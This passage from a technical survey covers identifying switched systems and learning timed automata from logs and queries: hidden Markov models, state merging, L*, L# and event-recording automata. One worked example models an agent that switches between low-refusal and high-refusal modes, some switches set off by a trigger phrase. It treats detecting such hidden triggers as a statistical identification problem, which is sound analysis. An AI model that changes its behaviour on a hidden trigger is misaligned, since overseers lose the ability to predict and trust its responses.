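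*Stochastic Optimization for Switch-System Identification under Errors-in-Variables* (Garehmohammadlou, Shirani Faradonbeh and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to work by Vidal, Ma and others in the early 2000s. The approach has two weaknesses. If a reading from the first mode has an error $e$, the product becomes $e\,((a-b)x+e)$ instead of zero, so the size of the disturbance depends on how far apart the modes are. The number of unknowns also grows quickly, from two for two modes with one coefficient each to 125 for five modes with four coefficients each. Moradvandi and colleagues report that recent work combines the algebraic step with clustering or optimisation, partly to cope with large, noisy datasets.

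### Searching for the best fit

Another approach is to state the whole problem as one optimisation and solve it exactly. In the mixed-integer version, a variable $X_{i,t}$ equals 1 if mode $i$ is active at time $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the program minimises

$$\sum_t\sum_i X_{i,t}\,(y_t-\theta_i\cdot x_t)^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i X_{i,t}=1 \text{ for every } t .$$

Every reading adds more of these yes-or-no variables, which makes long logs hard to handle. Lauer (2017), in *Global optimization for low-dimensional switching linear regression and bounded-error estimation*, removes them by letting the coefficients determine the labels. The quantity to minimise becomes

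$$J(\theta)=\sum_t \min_i\,(y_t-\theta_i\cdot x_t)^2 ,$$

and the number of unknowns no longer depends on the length of the log. His algorithm divides the range of possible coefficients into boxes. For each box it calculates an error that no coefficients inside can beat, partly by letting every reading choose its own favourite coefficients from the box. If that figure is worse than the best solution found so far, the algorithm discards the box, and otherwise it splits the box in two. It stops when the best solution is provably within a set tolerance of the optimum for the starting range.

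On a laptop, this took about 67 seconds for 10,000 readings from two modes with five coefficients each. The time depends much more on the number of coefficients and modes than on the number of readings. With four coefficients per mode, going from two modes to three raised the average time from 12 seconds to 34 minutes.

Sparse optimisation is faster but needs a favourable mix of data. With the right coefficients for one mode, the errors are close to zero at every reading from that mode. The method therefore looks for coefficients that bring as many errors as possible close to zero, removes the readings they explain, and starts again on the rest. Maximising the number of such errors exactly is a hard combinatorial problem, so the method minimises the sum of the absolute errors instead. That works well when one mode produces a large share of the readings, because readings from the other modes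 then act like outliers.

Lauer compared this shortcut with his own search, which in this test also extracts one mode at a time. The table gives the normalised squared error in the coefficients, with running time in brackets.

| Modes | Readings | Sum of absolute errors | Global search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 0.0502 (0.2 s) | 0.0018 (67 s) |
| 3 | 3,000 | 0.00003 (3.4 s) | 0.00003 (123 s) |
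| 5 | 300 | 2.81 (0.2 s) | 0.0052 (417 s) |
| 5 | 3,000 | 2.09 (5.6 s) | 0.00025 (926 s) |

With three modes, the shortcut performed as well as the full search when given more data. With five modes, each produced only about a fifth of the readings, and ten times as much data barely helped.

Even the best possible fit mislabels some readings. One of Lauer's test systems follows $y_t=-0.9y_{t-1}+u_t$ in one mode and $y_t=0.7y_{t-1}-u_t$ in the other. If the last output was 1 and the input is 0.8, both rules predict $-0.1$, so the reading can't reveal which mode produced it. When the two predictions are close but not equal, noise can make a reading fit the wrong rule better.

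The order of the readings can help identify modes when switching looks random. Zheng and Ye (2024), in *A Two-stage Identification Method for Switched Linear Systems*, give an example with eight readings, the first four from one mode and the last four from another. The labelling with the smallest error swaps the labels of two readings, which biases the fitted rule. An investigator who knows that the system switched only once can find the correct labelling. Their method assumes that the system stays in each mode for a minimum dwell time, uses this assumption to cut the log into segments, and then applies sparse optimisation to find the rules. The assumption suits industrial processes, which rarely switch in quick succession, but not systems that do.

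### Fractional labels

Two recent methods replace all-or-nothing labels with weights. Iwasaki and colleagues let each reading belong partly to several modes, with weights that add up to one. Finding the weights with the rules fixed is a convex problem, as is finding the rules with the weights fixed, so any local minimum in either step is also a global one. Finding both together is not convex, so the method still alternates between the two steps and can still get stuck at a solution that isn't the best. At the end, it assigns each reading to the mode with the largest weight.

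They tested it on an oscillator whose damping is 0.1 on one side of its centre and 0.5 on the other. The simplest version took 59 seconds and a mathematically tighter one took 700 seconds. Both identified the right mode for 99.95% of the test points. The data included the oscillator's position, velocity and acceleration, which made the task easier than it would be from the output alone.

Garehmohammadlou and colleagues also use weights, but they make neighbouring readings influence each other. Without that influence, the weight of mode $k$ at time $t$ would be

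$$q_{tk}=\frac{\pi_k\,e^{-\ell_{tk}/T}}{\sum_h \pi_h\,e^{-\ell_{th}/T}} ,$$

where $\ell_{tk}$ is the mode's squared error on that reading, scaled for noise, and $\pi_k$ is the mode's overall share of the log. The setting $T$ controls how soft the labels are, and the algorithm lowers it gradually so that the labels sharpen. A penalty on changes in the weights from one reading to the next discourages rapid switching, and a second penalty removes modes that the data do not need. The user therefore supplies an upper limit on the number of modes instead of the exact number, but must also know how noisy the measurements are. In simulations, the method recovered the structure accurately and scaled better than trying every possible structure in turn. It is still an alternating method, and its authors do not claim that it finds the best solution overall.

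### Hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model replaces the switching penalty, which has to be set by hand, with a probability that the data can help estimate. The model has a transition matrix, whose entry $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the next mode is $j$ if the current mode is $i$, and output probabilities $b_j(y)$, each the probability of output $y$ in mode $j$.

Take an agent that either refuses or carries out each of a series of similar requests. It refuses 5% of them in mode A and 60% in mode B. Before each request, including the first, it stays in its mode with probability 0.95 and changes with probability 0.05, so

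$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.05&0.95\end{pmatrix}.$$

It starts in B with probability 0.05. By the time of the first request, the probability of B is $0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.05=0.095$. If the agent then refuses, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.095\times0.6}{0.095\times0.6+0.905\times0.05}\approx0.56 .$$

The same two steps, predicting the mode and then correcting for the response, apply to each later request.

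| Request | Response | Probability of B before the response | Probability of B after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses | 0.095 | 0.56 |
| 2 | Refuses | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 3 | Complies | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 4 | Complies | 0.75 | 0.56 |

After one refusal, the mode is still almost undecided, but after two in a row it is very likely B. The second refusal adds so much because modes persist. If the agent picked its mode afresh each time, with a 0.095 chance of B, the probability of B after any refusal would be 0.56, however many refusals came before it. Compliance is weaker evidence than refusal because the agent carries out 40% of requests even in mode B. It takes two compliant responses to undo the effect of the second refusal.

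The general form of this calculation is the forward recursion,

$$\alpha_t(j)=b_j(y_t)\sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\,P_{ij},$$

where $\alpha_t(j)$ is the joint probability of all the outputs so far and of being in mode $j$ now. Dividing each $\alpha_t(j)$ by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. The sum itself is the probability of the whole record under the model, which is useful for comparing models. The recursion covers every possible mode sequence without listing them, so for two modes and 100 requests it needs a few hundred multiplications instead of $2^{100}$ separate cases.

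The forward recursion uses only the evidence up to each request. If the log is complete, a similar pass backwards from the end adds the later evidence. In the example, the probability that the agent was already in B at the first request rises from 0.56 to 0.90 when the second refusal is included.

An investigator may instead want the single most probable sequence of modes, called the Viterbi path. The algorithm that finds it works like the forward recursion, but it keeps the largest term instead of summing them all, and records which earlier mode that term came from. After two refusals, the path is B, B, which has about 90% of the total probability.

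The Viterbi path can disagree with the running probabilities. Suppose the agent complies many times, refuses once, and then complies many times again. The running probability of B rises to 0.52 at the refusal, but the Viterbi path for the whole log stays in A because a visit to B would require two switches. Visiting B for that one refusal contributes a factor of $0.05\times0.6\times0.05=0.0015$, while staying in A contributes $0.95\times0.05\times0.95=0.045$. With these numbers, it takes three refusals in a row to move the path into B.

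### Learning the probabilities

In practice the investigator doesn't know the refusal rates or the transition matrix and has to infer them from the order of the responses. Over a long log, this agent spends half its time in each mode and refuses 32.5% of requests. An agent with a single mode could have the same overall rate, but it would refuse at that rate whether or not it had refused the previous request. The two-mode agent refuses 53% of the requests that follow a refusal and only 22% of those that follow a compliant response.

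The standard fitting method is expectation-maximisation. It begins with guessed probabilities and uses the forward and backward passes to calculate how likely each mode was at each request. It then re-estimates everything, with those likelihoods as weights. The new refusal rate for B, for instance, is

$$\frac{\sum_t \Pr(\text{B at } t)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{refusal at } t]}{\sum_t \Pr(\text{B at } t)} ,$$

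where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The new transition probabilities come from the expected number of switches in the same way. The method repeats both steps until the numbers settle.

This is another alternating method, with probabilities in place of fixed labels. Each round makes the record at least as probable as before, but the result again depends on the starting guess. If both modes start with the same refusal rate, are equally likely at the outset and follow the symmetric transition matrix above, the method assigns every request half to A and half to B. Both modes then get the overall refusal rate of 32.5%, and further rounds will not separate them.

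The same scheme can fit more complicated modes. *Neural network-based identification of state-space switching nonlinear systems* (Zhang, Yu and Fabiani, 2025) represents each mode's rules with small neural networks and the switching with a transition matrix. The method estimates the modes by moving a short window along the log and comparing the possible mode sequences inside it. In a simulation with two nonlinear modes and 1,000 readings, it labelled every reading correctly. On another simulated system with heavy noise, it achieved a fit of 89%, compared with 69% for an earlier method, but it was slightly less accurate than that method when there was very little noise. The user must specify the number of modes.

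Zhang and colleagues also assume that the mode sequence is independent of the inputs. This is doubtful in one of their tests, which uses data from a real battery that switches between charging and discharging. The inputs are the current and the voltage, and the direction of the current would normally reveal the mode. The assumption may do little harm to the predictions, but a model built on it cannot show that an input causes the switching.

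### Switching that depends on the state

A hidden Markov model links each output only to the current mode. In a switching linear dynamical system, each mode is instead a rule for how a continuous state moves. Linderman, Blei and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, write the standard version in three steps, given here with slightly different letters:

$$\Pr(s_{t+1}=j\mid s_t=i)=P_{ij},$$
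$$x_{t+1}=M_{s_{t+1}}x_t+c_{s_{t+1}}+v_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+d+w_t .$$

Both the mode and the state $x_t$ are now hidden. The active mode's matrix $M$ and constant $c$ determine how the state changes, and $C$ and $d$ turn the state into the output $y_t$. The terms $v_t$ and $w_t$ are noise. For the thermostat, $x_t$ would be the true room temperature and $y_t$ the reading from an imperfect sensor.

In this model the chance of a switch depends only on the current mode. If a room with a thermostat cools for about 20 readings at a time, the switching probability would be about 0.05 per reading, whatever the temperature. The average dwell time would be right, but individual dwell times would vary too much. In data generated from the model, 23% of cooling periods would last five readings or fewer, and about one in 20 would last more than 60, long enough for the room to fall from 22 degrees to 12.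 The model can therefore label the modes in a log well without containing any information about what makes the heater come on.

The recurrent version makes the switching probability depend on the state. With two modes it becomes a logistic regression:

$$\Pr(\text{switch}\mid s_t,x_t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{s_t}+R_{s_t}\cdot x_t)}} .$$

The weights $R$ and constant $r$ can differ between modes. With the heater off, a weight of $-20$ and a constant of 360 would give a slightly blurred guard at 18 degrees, with a 2% chance of switching at 18.2 degrees and a 98% chance at 17.8. With the heater on, different values could put the guard at 22. A simpler variant, in which the next mode depends on the state but not on the current mode, could not represent this thermostat, because either mode is possible at 20 degrees.

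Linderman and colleagues compared the two versions on a simulated point that moves round an oval track, with four modes for different parts of the track. Both recovered the modes from 10,000 time steps. When they generated new data from the fitted models, the recurrent version produced regular laps, while the standard version switched at the wrong places and produced very different paths. They also fitted the recurrent version to the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system that swings between two roughly flat loops. The fitted model found the two loops and correctly placed a switch inside a stretch of data they had withheld.

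The researchers also applied the model to real data, the movements of five basketball players in one game, with about 256,000 positions in all. They set the number of modes at 30, and the model learned the type of movement in each mode and where on the court players tended to use it. One mode was a drive towards the hoop, which LeBron James used most often. The researchers chose and named the modes they displayed, and there was no list of true modes to compare them with.

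The switching probability can also depend on inputs, which is how the model could reveal a trigger in the refusal example. Suppose that 8% of requests contain a certain phrase, and that the agent moves from A to B with probability 0.5 when the phrase appears and 0.01 when it doesn't. A hidden Markov model that ignores the phrase would estimate an average switching probability of about 0.05, and the switching would look random. A recurrent model with the phrase as an input could recover both probabilities, with a constant of $-4.6$ and a weight of 4.6.

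An investigator can also look for the trigger in a separate step. *Identification of Switched Linear Systems* (2021) describes labelling the readings first, with no assumption about the switching, and then using a classifier to find the region in which each mode applies. Iwasaki and colleagues did this for their oscillator and recovered the boundary at its centre almost exactly. The recurrent model instead labels the readings and learns the trigger at the same time, so what it learns about the trigger can help it label ambiguous readings.

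Both approaches find only a statistical association between switches and the variables the investigator included. If the phrase is missing from the data, the recurrent model may attribute the switching to something that tends to accompany the phrase, or to chance. The recurrent model, like Dainarx, would learn a temperature guard from an undisturbed log of the heater on a fixed timer. When the state is hidden, the data determine its coordinates only up to an invertible transformation, so a boundary in those coordinates may not correspond to any quantity the investigator recognises.

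## How are timed automata learned from event logs and queries?

Timed automata can represent the heater on a fixed timer, which the guard-learning methods above would misidentify as a thermostat. The algorithms that learn them use time-stamped events, such as messages, commands or button presses. The investigator first maps the raw events to a small set of symbols, a step called abstraction. Most of these algorithms extend older methods that ignore time.

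### Merging states in a log

For a log, the standard method begins with a prefix tree, which has one state for each distinct beginning of a trace, so two traces share a path until they first differ. The tree reproduces the log exactly but does not generalise to other sequences. A state-merging algorithm then combines states with similar futures until no such pairs remain. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) gives an example with 20 traces that all begin with $a$ and end with $b$. The tree has at least 18 states, but only three remain after merging. The resulting automaton accepts every sequence that begins with $a$ and ends with $b$, including those not in the log.

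Merging two states can force other merges. If both states have a transition for the same event, the states those transitions lead to must also merge, or the automaton would have two possible next states. Finding the smallest automaton that fits a log is NP-hard, so FlexFringe, the software that Verwer and Hammerschmidt describe, uses a greedy method. It keeps a core of settled states and compares each state just outside the core with those inside. It merges the outside state with a core state that matches, or adds it to the core if none do. FlexFringe usually starts with the states that the log visits most often, because there is the most evidence about them.

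Alergia, a well-known algorithm from 1994, uses a statistical test to decide whether two futures are similar. Suppose that a certain event followed $f_1$ of the $n_1$ visits to one state and $f_2$ of the $n_2$ visits to another. Alergia treats the two frequencies as equal if

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right),$$

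where $\alpha$ controls how readily the test separates states. The algorithm repeats the comparison for every event and then for the states that follow.

For example, a device might report an error 30% of the time after one history and 50% of the time after another, a difference of 0.2. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 visits to each state, the bound is about 0.27, so Alergia merges the states. With 400 visits to each, the bound falls to about 0.14 and Alergia keeps them separate, so more data can reveal more states. With only ten visits to each, the frequencies would have to differ by more than 0.86. Because Alergia merges states unless it has evidence that they differ, a mode that the system rarely enters can easily be merged into another.

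*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that uses a chi-squared test instead, and reports that this test distinguishes states better but produces slightly larger automata. In the example above, a chi-squared test at the 5% level would separate the two states after about 47 visits to each, while Alergia's bound requires about 185.

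If the system also receives inputs, raw event frequencies can mislead, because they partly reflect the user's choices. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) therefore compares output frequencies separately for each input. Its algorithm, IOAlergia, merges two states only if their outputs look compatible for every input, both immediately and later on. An investigator can also use prior knowledge to rule out some merges that the statistics alone would permit. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car alarm, where the learner may assume that each state of the model corresponds to only one physical state of the car.

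An ordinary log contains only sequences that happened, and Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify every regular language from such positive examples alone.

### Learning through queries

An investigator who can choose the inputs can use L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, which relies on two kinds of query. A membership query runs one sequence on the system and records the result. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, returns a counterexample, a sequence for which the automaton and the system give different results. Angluin's version learns from yes-or-no answers, but the same idea works for systems with richer outputs.

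In this example, the thermostat box turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22. The heater starts off, and the possible inputs are a cold reading of 17 degrees, a mild one of 20 and a hot one of 23. L\* records the answers to its queries in an observation table, whose rows are input histories and whose columns are possible continuations.

| Readings so far | Output if next is cold | Output if next is mild | Output if next is hot |
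|---|---|---|---|
| None | On | Off | Off |
| Cold | On | On | Off |
| Mild | On | Off | Off |
| Hot | On | Off | Off |
| Cold, cold | On | On | Off |
| Cold, mild | On | On | Off |
| Cold, hot | On | Off | Off |

Only two different rows appear, so the learner proposes an automaton with two states. The history "cold" leads to a new state because a mild reading after it gives a different output. Every other history leads to one of the two known states. The learner has found the box's persistent mode with 21 short experiments.

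Now suppose the box also has a safety lock, which turns the heater off permanently after three hot readings in a row. The table would look the same, so the learner would propose the same two states. An equivalence query could return the counterexample "hot, hot, hot, cold", after which the automaton predicts "on" but the box stays off. The learner adds the beginnings of this sequence as rows. The row for three hot readings contains only "off", so it becomes a new state. The row for two hot readings still matches the row for none, even though one more hot reading locks the box only in the first case. L\* resolves the contradiction by adding the column "hot, then cold", which separates the two rows. Another column of the same kind separates one hot reading from none, giving five states in total.

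The learner tried three hot readings only because of the counterexample. Testers cannot run an equivalence query on a real black box, so they approximate one with a finite set of tests.

Newer algorithms often replace the table with a tree. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) describes one of them, L#, as the state of the art. *State Matching and Multiple References in Adaptive Active Automata Learning* (2024) explains that L# stores every answer in an observation tree. Part of the tree, the basis, contains states that tests have already shown to differ from one another. The frontier contains the states one step beyond the basis. L# matches a frontier state to a basis state only after finding inputs that distinguish the frontier state from every other basis state. If the frontier state differs from all basis states, it joins the basis.

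L# runs more experiments when Alergia would merge two states for lack of evidence. It proposes an automaton only once every frontier state has exactly one match, so each counterexample leads to a new state in the basis.

### Why clock resets are hard to learn

Untimed methods fail when only the timing of events matters. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (Ho, Krishna and Madnani, 2026) gives the example of a scheduler that releases and completes two tasks. In one trace, the first task finishes after 3.5 units of time. In another, it takes 12.5 and misses its deadline. Both traces have the same events in the same order, so they are identical without the time stamps.

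Even with time stamps, a trace does not show which events reset a clock. The system's behaviour does not always determine the resets either. Doveri, Ganty and Srivathsan (2026) point out in *A Myhill-Nerode Characterization and Active Learning for One-Clock Timed Automata* that different automata with the same behaviour may reset their clocks at different points in the same trace.

Consider a device that answers "ready" if a message comes within five seconds of the last one and "log in" if it comes later. A short log might look like this, with the first reply taken as the starting point:

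| Time of message (seconds) | Reply | Time since last message | Time since last "log in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Log in | – | – |
| 2 | Ready | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Ready | 2 | 4 |
| 11 | Log in | 7 | 11 |
| 14 | Ready | 3 | 3 |

The device's actual rule explains every reply, but so does a rival rule under which a session lasts five seconds from the last "log in", however many messages arrive. The automata for the two rules have the same single state and five-second guards, and both reset the clock after "log in". The only difference is that the device's automaton also resets the clock after "ready".

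The choice of reset also changes which thresholds fit the log. If every message restarts the clock, "ready" follows delays of up to three seconds and "log in" follows a delay of seven, so the threshold is between three and seven seconds. If only "log in" restarts it, the same replies put the threshold between four and 11 seconds. An investigator therefore cannot estimate the threshold properly without knowing which messages restart the clock. Each message doubles the number of possible reset patterns, so a log of ten messages has 1,024.

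A well-chosen query shows which rule the device follows. The investigator restarts the device, sends a message to get the "log in" reply, and sends two more at three-second intervals. The device answers "ready" to the last message. Under the rival rule, it would answer "log in", because six seconds would have passed since the session began. If every long gap between messages in a log also ends a session, the log cannot distinguish the two rules, however many such gaps it contains.

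Once the resets are known, finding the threshold is easier, especially if it is a whole number. A guard with whole-number limits treats delays of 2.1 and 2.9 seconds alike. If no guard uses a number above five, there are 12 kinds of delay to distinguish: the six whole numbers from zero to five, the five gaps between them, and everything longer than five. For thresholds that are not whole numbers, Ho and colleagues suggest rescaling time. Multiplying every time stamp by ten turns a threshold of 4.7 seconds into 47, but this greater precision requires more tests because the number of kinds of delay grows from 12 to 96.

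### Restricting how clocks work

Many learners avoid the reset problem by restricting the automaton. The main classes differ in how much the visible events reveal about the clocks.

| Class | Clocks or timers | When they restart |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time automata | One clock | At every event |
| Event-recording automata | One clock for each type of event | When that type of event occurs |
| One-clock automata | One clock | At transitions the learner must discover |
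| Mealy machines with timers | Timers that count down | When a transition sets them |

The five-second device is a real-time automaton if each message and its reply count as one event. Its clock always shows the time since the last event, which the investigator can calculate from the log. The rival rule doesn't fit this class, because "ready" doesn't reset its clock.

An event-recording automaton can express both rules. If "log in" and "ready" are separate types of event, the learner can read from the log how long ago each last occurred, and only has to find which of these times the guards depend on. In principle, this class can represent any timed automaton if the investigator can add new event types. This is little help with a black box, because the new types would have to mark clock resets that the log does not record.

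A Mealy machine is a finite-state machine with outputs. A Mealy machine with timers suits a device that acts by itself when time runs out. For example, if a device sent a "session closed" signal after five seconds, an investigator could send it messages at different times and see which of them delayed the signal. Doveri and colleagues note that a series of experiments can reveal such timeouts, which makes learning easier.

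In a one-clock automaton, the events don't determine the clock resets, so the learner has to infer them. LearnTA, a tool Masaki Waga introduced in 2023, learns deterministic timed automata with any number of clocks. However, a language can have several such automata, and Waga's theory does not define a standard one.

### Learning event-recording automata from examples

*Learning Event-recording Automata Passively* (Majumdar, Mukherjee and Raskin, 2025) adapts state merging to event-recording automata. Its algorithm, LEAP, takes positive examples, which the automaton must accept, and negative ones, which it must reject. LEAP builds a prefix tree from the positive examples and tries merging states. It allows a merge unless the resulting automaton would accept a negative example.

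The examples can be symbolic, so one can cover many possible timings. Majumdar and colleagues illustrate this with an alarm that must sound immediately if someone presses a button twice within one unit of time. One positive example consists of a press, another press at most one unit later, and an immediate alarm. The first seven examples produced an automaton that wrongly allowed two widely spaced presses to be followed immediately by a third without an alarm. Adding an eighth example that ruled this out produced the correct automaton.

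Checking a merge is harder than in the untimed case because the program has to decide whether some choice of exact times would satisfy both the merged automaton and a negative example. Majumdar and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete and use a constraint solver to solve it.

They compared LEAP with LearnTA on ten targets, five of which appear below. LearnTA's counts include both membership and equivalence queries.

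| Target | LEAP examples | LEAP states | LearnTA queries | LearnTA states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button alarm | 8 | 3 | 131 | 3 |
| Unbalanced-1 | 16 | 4 | 2,400 | 8 |
| Unbalanced-3 | 16 | 4 | 46,220 | 16 |
| $L_8$ | 28 | 10 | 141,635 | 257 |
| PC | 176 | 19 | 1,613,401 | 38 |

The two Unbalanced targets differ only in the largest time constant. LearnTA needed about 19 times as many queries for the target with the larger constant, while LEAP needed no more symbolic examples. LEAP also found smaller automata, partly because it allows more than one possible next state after an event. For $L_8$, whose pattern has length eight, any deterministic event-recording automaton needs a number of states that is exponential in that length.

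These counts do not show that LEAP needs less information than LearnTA, because people who knew the intended behaviour wrote LEAP's examples by hand, whereas LearnTA had to discover the behaviour through queries. When Majumdar and colleagues split the symbolic examples into words that each cover only one combination of timing intervals, the button alarm needed 75 examples and 87 seconds instead of eight examples and 0.1 seconds, and seven of the ten targets hit the 15-minute limit. A recorded trace has exact times, so it would enter LEAP in this more detailed form. An ordinary log also lacks negative examples. LEAP can recover any event-recording language from a suitable sample, but the evidence supports using it to write specifications more than to identify a black box from its logs.

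### Finding the resets of a single clock

Doveri and colleagues address the case in which the events do not determine the resets. They start from the Myhill–Nerode theorem for untimed automata, which treats two histories as equivalent if every continuation has the same result after both. Each group of equivalent histories becomes one state of the smallest deterministic automaton, so the behaviour determines the states.

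With a clock, the behaviour must also determine when the clock resets. Doveri and colleagues reset it after a history if an automaton with a single clock starting from zero could handle everything that might follow. Under the device's actual rule, this is always possible after "ready", because the next five-second limit starts from that message. Under the rival rule, if a message arrives 2.4 seconds after "log in", the session has 2.6 seconds left. A new clock with whole-number guards could not measure that limit, so the old clock must keep running.

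This rule gives each one-clock behaviour a standard automaton. No other automaton of a certain restricted form has fewer states or a smaller largest constant for the same behaviour. Automata of this form can still express every one-clock behaviour. Earlier algorithms for one-clock automata could return different automata for the same behaviour in different runs, so an investigator could not compare two results just by checking whether the automata were identical. Doveri and colleagues also show that the resets and the responses to delays in multiples of half a unit determine the whole behaviour. A delay halfway between two consecutive whole numbers represents all the delays between them.

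Their learning algorithm is efficient if the teacher also reports the resets. It needs at most on the order of

$$m\,n^2K\,|\Sigma|$$

membership queries, where $m$ is the length of the longest counterexample, $n$ is the number of groups of equivalent histories, $K$ is the largest constant and $|\Sigma|$ is the number of event types. For $m=3$, $n=3$, $K=5$ and one event type, this expression equals 135.

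A real black box doesn't report its resets. The learner then keeps a separate observation table for every possible assignment of resets and works on all of them in parallel. With $H=K+n$, the bound on membership queries becomes

$$O\!\left(2^{H^3m2^m|\Sigma|}\,H^3m2^m|\Sigma|\right).$$

For the same small numbers, the exponent is 12,288. This is a worst-case upper bound, and a practical program might need far fewer queries. Doveri and colleagues have not implemented their approach, but they suggest that it leaves fewer resets to guess than an earlier one-clock method that uses constraint solvers. They establish that a standard automaton exists and that queries can find it, though the bound indicates that the search may become much harder when the resets are hidden.

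### Systems with several clocks and components

A black box may contain several components, each with its own clock. A learner that treats them as one automaton has to handle combinations of their states, and nine components with three states each could have up to 19,683 combinations. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems*, instead learn a separate real-time automaton for each component while querying only the complete system. The investigator must know how many components there are and which events each takes part in. The investigator then also knows when each clock resets, because a component's clock restarts whenever that component takes part in an event.

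To test one component, the algorithm looks for a sequence that the others are already known to allow. If the complete system rejects that sequence, the component under test must be the one rejecting it. When no such sequence is available, the answer for that component remains unknown. Similarly, a counterexample from the whole system does not always show which component's model is wrong, so the algorithm may change the wrong one and later have to undo the change. It backtracked in 112 of its 213 successful runs on random systems.

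Chen and colleagues tested the method on 240 random systems with two to four components, each with two or three states. They compared it with two methods that learn a single automaton, one using an observation table and the other a classification tree. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds.

| Result | Single automaton, table | Single automaton, tree | Separate components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems solved, out of 240 | 89 | 175 | 213 |
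| Three components with three states each, out of 30 | 0 | 8 | 23 |
| Four components with two states each, out of 30 | 3 | 4 | 23 |
| Average membership queries | 214.6 | 435.2 | 367.7 |
| Average equivalence queries | 33.8 | 28.2 | 14.3 |

The query averages cover the 85 systems that all three methods solved. Learning the components separately saved mainly equivalence queries, which usually take more work to answer. The new method's lead in the number of systems solved was largest among the more complex systems. The two single-automaton methods did not need the same information about how the components divide events, but Chen and colleagues gave them the exact largest time constant for each clock, which the new method did not need.

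The new method also learned all six systems adapted from published case studies and software examples, with a limit of 600 seconds. The tree method learned two and the table method one. The new method took 40 seconds on a nine-component model based on AUTOSAR, a standard for car software. On Fischer's protocol, which coordinates access to a shared resource, it took 470 seconds and the tree method took 4.5, so learning components separately is not always faster.

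In all these experiments, the teacher had direct access to the true model and could give exact answers, including the shortest counterexample. The algorithm is not generally guaranteed to finish, but if it does finish with such a teacher, the learned components together reproduce the system's timed behaviour exactly.

The learned models of individual components may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues give an example with two components that must both allow an event before it can happen. The first allows it only after a delay of more than five units. The second allows two such events 3.5 units apart, but its learned model does not. No query to the complete system can reveal this error, because the first component always blocks events that close together.

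## How much data does identification need, and of what kind?

The system's behaviour during recording matters more than the length of the log. Every mode has to appear. For example, a year of thermostat readings taken with the heater off can't be used to identify how the system behaves when heating. Each visit to a mode also has to last long enough for a method to detect where it begins and ends, and the inputs have to vary enough to determine the mode's rule.

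### Seeing every mode

Suppose that a mode appears in a fraction $p$ of traces and that the traces are independent. One trace misses the mode with probability $1-p$, so the probability that $n$ traces all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n .$$

If each trace has probability $p=0.001$ of showing the mode, 1,000 traces still have a 37% chance of missing it. It takes about 3,000 traces, or roughly $3/p$, to have a 95% chance of seeing the mode at least once. One sighting is rarely enough to learn a rule or a guard, and it takes about 15,700 traces to have a 95% chance of at least ten that show the mode.

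An investigator usually doesn't know $p$, but can use the same calculation to put an upper bound on it. If 3,000 independent traces show no sign of a further mode, the investigator can be 95% confident that any single missing mode appears in fewer than about one trace in 1,000.

A complete model needs every transition as well as every mode. If there are $r$ transitions and each appears in at least a fraction $p$ of traces, the chance of missing at least one is no greater than the sum of the chances of missing each. This is the union bound, and it gives

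$$r(1-p)^n \le r e^{-pn} \le \delta \quad\text{whenever}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(r/\delta)}{p}.$$

For 20 transitions, $p=0.001$ and a 5% risk of missing any, $n$ is about 6,000, only twice the number needed for one transition. If the rarest transition were ten times rarer, $n$ would be ten times larger.

These figures can be far too optimistic when traces are not independent. Suppose that 3,000 traces come from 30 devices, and that one device in 1,000 has a fault that shows in all its traces. The log then has only a 3% chance of containing the fault, because it samples 30 devices rather than 3,000. Readings within one long trace are often not independent either. If a mode takes up 0.1% of the time but lasts 100 readings on average, the system enters it about once in 100,000 readings, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 300,000 readings.

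The recording conditions also have to resemble later use. If no kind of trace is more than $C$ times as common in later use as it was during recording, a mode with frequency $q$ in later use had a frequency of at least $q/C$ in the log. The investigator may therefore need $C$ times as many traces. If later use includes conditions that never occurred during recording, no number of traces is enough. For example, a heating system's frost protection will not appear in a log made in summer, however many houses it covers.

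### How long a visit must last

Without noise, a visit needs only a few more readings than the rule has unknown coefficients. With noise, the necessary length depends on how much the modes differ. *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection* (2018) gives a limit for the simplest case, a noisy signal whose average level jumps from time to time. Let $\kappa$ be the smallest jump, $\Delta$ the number of readings in the shortest segment, $\sigma$ the size of the noise and $N$ the length of the log. If

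$$\frac{\kappa\sqrt{\Delta}}{\sigma} < \sqrt{\ln N},$$

no method can locate the changepoints consistently, meaning that the error in their positions does not shrink to a negligible share of the log as the log grows.

In a log of 10,000 readings, the threshold is about nine readings per segment if the jump is as large as the noise, 37 if it is half as large and 921 if it is a tenth as large. These numbers are rough guides because the theorem describes the limit of long logs. The threshold rises slowly with $N$ because a longer log has more places where noise can look like a switch.

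### Inputs that reveal the rules

A long visit to a mode can still be uninformative. If someone left the heater on permanently, the room in Henzinger's model would settle at 50 degrees. Each reading of 50 would then be followed by another 50, and a slope of 0.5 and a constant of 25 would fit those readings as well as the true values of about 0.990 and 0.498.

Persistence of excitation is the requirement that rules this out. For a single ARX model, *A Tutorial on the Non-Asymptotic Theory of System Identification* (2023) defines it through the matrix

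$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} X_tX_t^{\top},$$

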